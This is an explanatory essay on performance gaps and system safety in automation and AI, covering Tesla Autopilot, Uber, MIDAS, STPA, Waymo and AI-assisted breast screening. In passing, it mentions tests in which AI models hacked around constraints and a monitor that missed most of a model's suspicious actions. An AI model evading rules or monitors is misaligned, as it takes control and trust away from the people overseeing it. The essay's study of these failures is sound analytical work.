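A developer might reply that a model that passes a large and varied test deserves some confidence in other uses too. Suppose that a system handles 300 independent cases without a failure. As with any error-free test of *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 1%. The rule comes from finding the failure rate *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

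(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound applies only to the mixture of uses from which the tester drew the cases, not to each use separately, because the test may have included very few cases of some uses.

| Trials of one particular use, all successful | Upper bound on its failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 0 | 100% |

A test may miss a rare use entirely. If one request in 1,000 is about chest pain, a random sample of 300 requests has a 74% chance of including none. A test also can't include uses that people invent after it is run.

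Khlaaf also objects that failure statistics suit hardware better than software. Hardware components fail at random, so engineers can measure how often they fail. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a fault causes the same failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February will pass 300 trials in March and then fail every time on that date. Engineers of safety-critical software therefore rely on rigorous design methods. Many of the methods for checking ordinary software don't work on machine learning, because the design determines how a model learns but not what it will learn.

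Her objection rules out drawing conclusions from 300 trials that are all alike. If a tester instead picks cases at random from everything people do with the system, the calculation is valid even for systematic faults, because chance determines which cases come up. But to do this the tester has to know what people do with the system, and nobody knows that about a general-purpose model before its release.

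### The curse of flexibility

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, argued earlier that the people who build software can also lose track of what it is for. A bridge-builder can add only as much weight as the steel can bear, but software has no such physical limit, so engineers can keep adding functions. When something goes wrong, they often add another layer instead of redesigning the whole. Eventually they are limited by how much they can understand. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility", and thinks the worst problems occur when people no longer know what their software is supposed to do or avoid.

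In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology extends the argument to general-purpose AI. Dobbe calls generative AI the epitome of the curse because even its developers know little about how a large model works inside. They also hope other companies will build products on it, an arrangement that separates the people who make the software from those who know the hospital or court where it will be used.

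Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. The argument has roughly these premises:

1. Safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, including the people and procedures around the software.
2. A general-purpose model has no particular setting.
3. To make a system safe, engineers have to understand its parts well enough to control the hazards that they create.
4. Large general-purpose models are too complex for anyone to understand that well.

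If safety depends on the setting and the model has no particular setting, nobody can truthfully call the model safe by itself. The same is true of a bolt or an electric motor, yet engineers build safe machines from both. The case against using these models in dangerous settings therefore depends on the claim that they are too hard to understand.

That is a serious problem where a single wrong output can kill someone. It matters less if the rest of the system can catch or tolerate errors. Dobbe accepts that a system can be safe even if one of its parts is unreliable. Aviation weather forecasts, for example, are sometimes wrong, but new measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

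Dobbe's advice is also more moderate than the word "oxymoron" suggests. Dobbe answers "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, and advises that many safety-critical projects may do better with simpler models that engineers can analyse. This leaves room for general-purpose AI in other work.

### Low stakes, broad tests and monitoring

Much of that other work is harmless. Nobody needs a safety assessment to reword an email or plan a birthday party. In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, submitted to a US government agency, Khlaaf wrote that the full procedures would be too rigorous for AI applications that are not critical. But people use the same chat window for trivial and serious questions, and they may not know which kind they are asking, since a headache is usually nothing but occasionally an emergency.

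Results on broad tests partly carry over to uses that nobody tested. A model that has followed instructions and summarised long documents well in many tests will probably manage a new task that combines the two. The fall in invented citations may be an example, if it came from general improvements in the models and not from new legal tools. However, benchmarks do not always measure what they are meant to, and a model that does well in one area can have a serious fault in another. The overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, for example, had done well on most of OpenAI's tests.

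Developers can also monitor what people do after release, which is how OpenAI found its mistake within days. Monitoring can reveal uses that nobody imagined, although by then people are already relying on them. Developers may also never hear about failures that other people discover, such as the invented citations found by judges and opposing lawyers. Charlotin started his database in April 2025, 22 months after Castel's order, because there was little data on the problem.

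Together, these replies make a reasonable case for releasing a general-purpose model for low-stakes uses and watching it closely. But they don't establish whether the model is safe for a new use on a hospital's patients, so somebody still has to evaluate that use, as Khlaaf proposes.

### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU AI Act regulates many systems by their use, much as Khlaaf recommends. A system's intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that its provider describes, so it serves some of the same functions as an operational design domain. The Act classes certain purposes as high-risk, such as screening job applications. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the instructions forbid a use but people will predictably ignore them, the provider must still assess the risks of that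 use.

This approach is hard to apply to a model with no stated purpose. According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, lawmakers left general-purpose models out of the first draft and added them as generative AI spread. The Act defines these models by the wide range of tasks they can perform. Their developers must document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to society. These duties don't require a developer to evaluate every use. Under *Article 113*, the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the provision for fining their developers on 2 August 2026.

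The law instead gives responsibility for a high-risk use to whoever introduces it. If a company changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. In an example from CEE Legal Matters' *How AI’s intended purpose could define companies’ EU regulatory burden*, Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. A lawyer quoted in the article called these provisions a "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it.

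Those duties have not started yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models.

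Even when the high-risk rules apply, they probably won't cover research like Schwartz's or the personal advice that people sought from ChatGPT. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges interpret the law, but not a lawyer's research for a client. Someone who asks a chatbot about a failing marriage is acting privately and has no duties under the Act. For these uses, the Act relies mostly on the developer's duties for the model as a whole. A developer can look for the risks of a use only if it has thought of that use or noticed it after release.

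## When the gap becomes a safety hazard

To find the performance gaps that can hurt people, safety engineers distinguish a harmful event from the conditions that make it possible.

A hazard exists before an accident causes any harm, meaning injury, loss or other damage that the people affected consider unacceptable. Nancy Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions (Dobbe, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). A car that drifts out of its lane while the driver reads a message is in a hazardous state, and whether an accident follows depends on what is in the next lane. Leveson's definition is practical because a carmaker can't control other traffic but can reduce the drifting.

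### Reliability and safety

Leveson argues that a system can be reliable without being safe, and safe without being reliable.

Automation can be dangerous even when every part works as specified. If a railway crossing barrier always comes down exactly 20 seconds before a train, it can trap a long lorry that needs 30 seconds to clear the tracks in front of the train. MCAS, the software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX, also did what its designers had specified.

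Leveson claims that safety doesn't always require high reliability. A lift can break down every month and still be safe if its brakes grip the rails whenever something goes wrong. The brakes themselves have to be reliable, but engineers can make this easier by using brakes that need power to stay open, so that a power failure also stops the lift. An aircraft in mid-flight has no equally safe way to stop, so its safety depends much more on keeping its engines and controls working. Engineers therefore have to check whether each system needs high reliability to be safe.

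### What makes a shortfall dangerous

A shortfall in performance becomes a hazard when the system has authority over something that matters, people rely on it, and nothing catches its errors in time. The Avianca case only partly met these conditions. The lawyers relied on ChatGPT, which invented court citations, but it could not decide the case, and the other side's lawyers caught the errors before the judge could rely on them.

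These conditions affect one another, because people check a system less when it seldom fails. Suppose a driving aid makes one dangerous error every 100 miles, and its drivers, who have learned to expect trouble, catch 99% of them. One error then goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. An improved version makes one error every 1,000 miles, but its drivers check it less and catch only 80%. One error now goes uncorrected every 5,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though the system makes a tenth as many errors. To keep the car as safe as it was, the drivers would have to catch at least 90%.

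The numbers are invented, and a large enough improvement in the machine would outweigh any loss of attention. But the example shows why testing the machine alone is not enough to tell whether the car is safe.

### Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot combined cruise control, which maintained a Tesla's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The driver had to supervise Autopilot constantly. Tesla intended Autosteer for motorways and similar roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

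The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, the agency analysed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. It set aside 489 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, the data were insufficient or the crash was unrelated to the inquiry. It sorted the other 467 into three groups.

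In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. These included all 13 of the fatal crashes among the 467, in which 14 people died. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could measure reaction time, an attentive driver could have seen the danger at least five seconds before the impact. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 155 metres in that time. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

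In another 111 crashes, the driver seems to have turned off Autosteer by accident. Moving the steering wheel far enough turned off Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered it. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds of the driver turning off Autosteer. Similar automation surprises have confused airline pilots, but these drivers had much less time to recover.

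The remaining 145 cars lost traction, for example on wet roads. Tesla had advised against using Autopilot in such conditions, which engineers would describe as outside its operational design domain.

NHTSA blamed the crashes on a mismatch between Autopilot's capabilities and its weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention. The drivers who crashed had satisfied Tesla's checks. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering, and then switched Autosteer off. The competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves, which encouraged the driver to stay involved.

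The agency concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In this kind of performance gap, the expectation is the user's own belief. The gap was dangerous because Autopilot controlled the steering and brakes, drivers relied on it, and neither the car nor the driver corrected its errors in time.

Investigators had identified much of the problem years before. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. As Dobbe recounts, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, found that the car was not designed to recognise a crossing lorry. It also found that Autopilot's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. In July 2023 another Tesla struck the side of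 a lorry turning across a highway in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA thought an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

### What crash counts leave out

These counts can't be used to tell whether Autopilot made driving more or less dangerous, because they don't include the miles driven on it. If Tesla's cars had covered a billion miles on Autopilot, 467 crashes would be one every 2.1 million miles. Over ten billion miles, they would be one every 21 million. The counts also leave out crashes that Autopilot prevented.

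Even the number of crashes is uncertain. The crash data Tesla received automatically came mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and only 18% of the crashes that American police recorded in 2021 set off an airbag, so Tesla was unaware of some crashes on Autopilot. Most of the competitors that NHTSA asked relied on customers to report crashes, so they may have known about an even smaller share of their own. A carmaker with better data can therefore appear to have the more dangerous product because it counts more of its crashes.

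A fair comparison would also need miles driven without Autopilot on similar roads. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a system that people use mainly on motorways will have a low crash rate even if it doesn't make driving safer.

NHTSA examined how the Autopilot crashes happened rather than simply comparing crash rates. This method is good at finding design weaknesses, but it can't show how much they matter. People driving without automation also hit things they had time to see, and the investigation doesn't establish how much more often Autopilot users did so.

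### The recall and its effects

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot. It told the regulator, NHTSA, that the controls might not be enough to "prevent driver misuse". NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable, which means the designer should have planned for it.

The recall was a software update with five parts, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). It made warnings larger on some models and checked drivers' attention more strictly near traffic controls off the motorway and just after they switched Autopilot on. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. The update also offered a setting that turned off the cruise control together with the steering, to prevent the confusion behind the 111 crashes. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that nearly 99% of the cars had the update by January 2026.

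NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall on the day it closed the original investigation. The agency had already found 20 crashes in updated cars. The table compares them with the earlier crashes.

| Kind of crash | Original investigation | Updated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something in the car's path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Lost grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

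The mix of crashes was almost the same before and after the update, so the update had not clearly eliminated any of the three kinds. But 20 crashes are too few to detect a moderate change in the mix, and the mix would also stay the same if the update had prevented half the crashes of each kind. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with and without Autopilot, before and after the update.

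There were better reasons to doubt the remedy. The new setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Testers found that covering the camera that watches the driver did not change when the warnings began.

The agency has also investigated Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla product that still needs a supervising driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns whether the system detects that its view of the road has deteriorated and warns the driver. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to a more advanced stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles and can lead to a recall, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*.

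### What to call a driver's assistant

NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much, since competitors used words like "assist" and "team". In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla had advertised a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars unless the company stopped using the word "Autopilot".

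Tesla complied and avoided the suspension. It dropped the Autopilot feature altogether in the United States and Canada but also sued to overturn the ruling (Carscoops, 2026). In its complaint, Tesla argued the regulators had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser.

In October 2026 Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". The company kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

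A more modest name should lower some buyers' expectations, but nobody has shown how many crashes the old names caused. Drivers also learn to trust a system from months of uneventful trips, whatever its name. The rest of the advertising hasn't changed much either. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the German website still describes the system as seven times safer than human drivers, based on an estimated US average. Unless that comparison allows for differences in roads, cars and drivers, it has the same weakness as comparing motorways with city streets.

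### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to identify her. Unlike the customers who overestimated Autopilot, the person in the driver's seat was an employee whose job was to watch for mistakes, but she was looking at her phone and did not brake in time.

Raji and Dobbe point out that everyone expects a test car to make errors, so safety depended on the arrangements for catching them. Uber's managers could review their drivers' behavior but rarely did. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and traced the company's part in the crash to its "inadequate safety culture".

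Uber's safeguard relied on work as imagined, in which an employee watches an automated car for hours without losing concentration. Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why people are bad at this. A better pedestrian detector would have made the crash less likely, but catching the software's next error would still have depended on the same neglected safeguard.

### MIDAS and harm through an office

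Automation can also do harm when it makes administrative decisions. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MIDAS), which compared claimants' records with those of their employers. When the records did not match, MIDAS could send the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could determine on its own that the claimant had committed fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from the person's wages and tax refunds.

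The agency later reviewed about 22,400 findings that MIDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

MIDAS got its authority from the Michigan agency's legal power to collect debts. Drivers using Autopilot had seconds to correct an error, while the agency had weeks or months before it took anyone's money. The extra time did not help, because the people who could have recognized that a finding was wrong often didn't know about it.

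System safety deals with machines, people and organisations together. It treats the agency's policy and its software as parts of one system, so engineers don't have to choose which to blame. Officials chose the deadline and the penalties, and clerks following the same rules on paper would have made many of the same mistakes, though more slowly and with more chances for someone to notice.

Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem. In the cheating investigation that flagged almost every English-language test in Britain, two staff members had to agree to invalidate a result. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that staff still rejected more than half of the tests, and suggests that automation bias was partly responsible. A reviewer who looks at one recording at a time may never notice that the software has flagged almost all of them.

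An appeal by the person affected can catch errors that a reviewer misses, but only if somebody acts on it. Hoffmann also describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set how many hours of home care disabled people received. It miscalculated their hours in more than 19% of cases because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. People complained repeatedly, but neither the state agency nor the software's seller found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look.

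### Moral crumple zones

After an accident, people often blame whoever was nearest to the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Elish compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, because the blamed operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

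One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor's core melted. Operators had shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was already too much. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in an important tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with blocked filters.

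Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that a contributing cause is not always the main thing to fix. Replacing the operators would have left the next crew with the same displays.

The Uber crash is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. That looks like a crumple zone, since the company had designed the job and neglected to supervise it. But the driver had a working brake and could have put the phone away, so she had much more control than the crew of the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had over MCAS. Elish's concept helps investigators notice when they have stopped looking too early, but courts cannot use it to decide how to divide the blame.

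Investigators can judge how much control someone really had by asking what that person could see, how long they had to act and whether anyone had trained them for the situation. Engineers can ask the same questions before an accident.

### STPA on one small example

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a systematic method for asking such questions. Leveson and John Thomas wrote its handbook, and engineers use it in aviation, railways, cars and defence. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, where a "controller" can be a person, a team or software that directs something else. Mylius (2025) describes four stages in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Suppose a clinic wants an AI agent to renew patients' repeat prescriptions.

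The clinic first lists the losses it wants to avoid, such as serious illness caused by a patient's medication. It then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as a patient taking a medicine that has become unsafe for them or running out of one they need. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the clinic must not keep supplying a medicine that has become unsafe for the patient".

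Next, the clinic draws the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. The doctor gives the agent instructions, the agent sends renewals to the pharmacist, and the pharmacist supplies the patient. Blood test results go to the doctor, and patients report side effects to the pharmacist. The drawing already shows a weakness, because neither the test results nor the side effect reports reach the agent.

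**Unsafe control actions.** The clinic then takes each action in the drawing and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the action "renew the prescription", the answers might be:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it | A patient with epilepsy runs out of medicine |
| The agent takes it when it shouldn't | A patient gets more of a drug that is damaging their kidneys |
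| The timing is wrong | The renewal arrives a week after the last tablet |
| It goes on too long or stops too soon | A two-week course of sleeping pills continues for a year |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the clinic works out how each unsafe action could happen. Dobbe says a controller needs a goal, a way to act, information about what it controls and an accurate model of how that works. The clinic can check which of these might be missing. In the kidney case, a blood test shows the damage, but the result goes only to the doctor. The doctor assumes the agent has seen it, the pharmacist assumes the doctor has approved the renewal, and the agent follows its instructions correctly.

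Nobody in this scenario has made an unusual mistake, and no component has broken. An engineer who examined only the agent might test its dosing thoroughly and still miss the danger. The clinic can remove the danger with little effort by sending test results to the agent and blocking renewals when there is no recent result. It should also decide who handles blocked renewals, or the new rule could leave patients without medicine.

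Some evidence suggests that the method finds real problems. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, Google made this judgement in hindsight, and the trial concerned the service's availability, not whether it could injure anyone.

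Mylius also applied STPA to a proposed safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company, and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. The leading developers identify dangers through workshops and discussions with experts, but their published safety frameworks don't describe a systematic method. But one analyst's demonstration cannot show how much STPA would add to a competent workshop on the same system.

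### Hazard analyses written by AI

STPA produces long lists because an analyst has to consider every action in four ways and then look for the causes of each. Mylius suggests that language models could take over more of this work from human experts.

Early results from using language models for hazard analysis were mixed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several of them. In one study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. In another, 64% of the models' responses to hazard analysis questions contained something useful. In a comparison of four models on a related method, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they produced were valid. ChatGPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models would get wrong.

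They also measure how often a list includes invalid hazards, which is less dangerous than leaving out real ones. An expert can delete an invalid hazard, but a missing one may go unnoticed until it hurts someone. Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI's list spend most of their effort checking it and become less likely to think of hazards outside it.

The order of work could therefore matter as much as the quality of the model. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards in a system and an AI finds 60%. If they work separately and their omissions are independent, together they miss 30% × 40% = 12% and find 88%. If the engineer reads the AI's list first and then finds only half of what it missed, together they find 80%. If the engineer finds less than a quarter of what the AI missed, together they find less than the 70% the engineer would have found alone.

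Siddique recommends that people write their own analysis before asking an AI to find gaps in it, or that the person and the AI work independently. This advice is sensible and takes little extra effort to follow. But the size of the effect comes from a mathematical model based partly on Siddique's own estimates, such as the assumption that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking. Someone still needs to measure how many hazards real engineers miss under each arrangement.

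### Limits of the method

STPA depends on an accurate diagram of the system, and the people who draw it may know only the work as imagined. If the pharmacist in the example approves renewals in batches at the end of the day, a diagram based on the clinic's written procedures will show a check that barely takes place. Analysts can reduce this problem by watching people work, but they cannot prove that the list of hazards is complete.

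The analyst also has to start with specific losses in a specific setting, so STPA suits the clinic's agent well but, for the reasons Khlaaf gave, is much less helpful for a general-purpose chatbot.

Engineers can't always enforce the constraints either. They can program ordinary software to refuse a renewal without a recent blood test, but they can't be sure that a learned model will follow that rule, as Anthropic's hacking tests showed. The clinic should therefore enforce the rule in separate software that the agent cannot change.

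The method also doesn't estimate how often anything will happen. Leveson considers this an advantage, because engineers can rarely justify precise probabilities for software or human behaviour, and a small made-up number can hide a serious danger. But a clinic cannot fix everything at once, and a regulator may have to decide whether a product that prevents some accidents and causes others should stay on the road. An STPA of Autopilot could have identified inattentive drivers as a hazard before the first car was sold, but NHTSA would still have needed mileage data to find out whether the cars were safer with Autopilot than without it.

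## Whether AI has widened the gap

A list of disappointing AI products can't show that AI has widened the performance gap, because automation without AI has disappointed buyers too. Drivers who used Autopilot and hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model expected more than they got, but so did airlines that bought the 737 MAX, whose flight-control system, MCAS, was ordinary software that did not learn from data. Showing that AI has widened the gap would require either a direct comparison with older automation or a good reason to expect AI to fall further short of expectations.

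The usual reasons combine into one argument:

1. People base their expectations of a system on a limited set of conditions, such as those of a test or demonstration.
2. The gap grows with the distance between those conditions and actual use, with the difficulty of inspecting the system, and with the range of its uses.
3. AI increases the distance, the difficulty and the range.
4. Therefore AI widens the gap.

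### Three meanings of "wider"

The claim that AI has widened the gap could mean that AI falls further short on average, that its shortfall is harder to predict, or that more people are exposed to that shortfall. One of these can be true while another is false. Suppose that an older program and an AI system are each advertised as handling 95% of cases correctly, and that each is used in five offices of equal size.

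| | Older program | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Cases handled correctly at each office | 85%, 85%, 85%, 85%, 85% | 95%, 95%, 95%, 90%, 65% |
| Average shortfall | 10 points | 7 points |
| Largest shortfall | 10 points | 30 points |
| People served each year | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Errors beyond the promised 5% | 1,000 | 70,000 |

The AI system has the smaller average gap, but a manager who installs it in a sixth office can't tell whether to expect no shortfall or one of 30 points. With the AI system, 70 times as many people also suffer an error that the seller had told them not to expect.

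The gap can also widen while performance improves. If the AI's seller had promised 100%, the AI would fall short by an average of 12 points, more than the older program does, but it would still handle 88% of cases correctly, compared with the older program's 85%.

### Testing the premises

People can avoid expecting too much of a system even though they can try it under only some of the conditions it will meet. A hospital that knows radiology models typically lose about 0.03 of AUC on outside patients can subtract 0.03 from the seller's figure before it buys. The model will still do worse than it did in the test, but the hospital will have expected that, so there will be no gap between its forecast and the model's performance.

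The argument therefore holds only if people also don't allow enough for the difference between test and use. METR's programmers still overrated their AI tools after weeks of using them, which supports this premise. But experts expected too little of AI on hard mathematics, which suggests that people don't always err in the same direction.

The claim about what makes the gap grow combines three claims, each supporting a different meaning of "wider". The average shortfall tends to grow as the conditions of use differ more from the test conditions. The best evidence is the review in which 81% of radiology algorithms did worse at outside hospitals.

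When a model is hard to inspect, the main effect is that its performance is harder to predict. Its faults are harder to find before they matter, as with the pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals. The inability to read a model's rules doesn't itself cause more errors.

A wide range of uses mainly increases the number of people who rely on AI for something that nobody has evaluated. A chatbot doesn't become worse at any task because people use it for a thousand purposes instead of ten.

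Whether AI increases all three factors depends on the kind of AI. Broad training data should reduce the distance for general-purpose models, but their tests can still differ greatly from how people use them. In the British study of medical advice, for example, the models' results when tested alone poorly predicted how well members of the public did when using them.

Neural networks are harder to inspect than most written programs, but large written programs are also hard to inspect, as Leveson argued long before chatbots existed. Modern agents also write out their reasoning, which older software never did. This reasoning is of limited help, since Anthropic's monitor missed most of Mythos 5's suspicious actions even when it could read the reasoning.

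A chatbot has many uses, while an AI system that reads mammograms has few. People have also long used spreadsheets for work that the makers never evaluated. But a spreadsheet adds up a column correctly whether the numbers are rents or drug doses. A language model can be accurate on one subject and unreliable on the next, so good results in one use are weaker evidence about another than they would be for a spreadsheet.

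The argument that AI has widened the gap is fairly strong if it means that the shortfalls of general-purpose models are less predictable and affect more people. The broader claim that AI of every kind falls further short on average is weak, and unusually good evidence on two AI systems counts against it.

### Waymo's driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

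| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The top row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, Waymo may have been lucky, but the 95% confidence interval for a count of three goes up to about nine, which would still be about 85% fewer than 58. There are too few crashes to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

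The human baseline comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles, and covers the kinds of road that the taxis use, excluding motorways. Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because a federal study estimated that people don't report 32% of them to the police. Without this adjustment, which favours Waymo, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

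The baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars with few safety features. The comparison is a good guide to what happens when Waymo's taxis replace the present mix of drivers, but it doesn't show that the taxis drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

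Waymo did this analysis itself. Its method has passed peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has since made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024.

According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's taxis drove about 50 million driverless miles and had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few miles to judge by. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as in Waymo's analysis.

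The check is not fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies supplied the crash reports. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a person would have reported. Still, a separate team using a different method found a large benefit, and both analyses would have to be badly wrong for the taxis to be more dangerous than the drivers they replace.

Waymo's taxis also avoid Autopilot's main weakness, because nobody has to sit behind the wheel and watch for rare mistakes. The project began at Google in 2009, but the public could not ride without a driver until 2020. Anyone who expected driverless cars everywhere within a few years was wrong about the timing, even though the cars turned out to be safe.

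### AI in Swedish breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested AI in Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that a program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read the roughly one-tenth that scored 10.

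Transpara also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. The radiologists read these mammograms first without the marks and then with them. This order let them form their own view before seeing the marks, although they could see the overall risk score from the start.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The final row of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women.

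| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found a larger share of the cancers, with no increase in false alarms. Earlier studies on stored mammograms had suggested that AI could save work without missing more cancers, so AI performed at least as well in practice as those studies had led people to expect.

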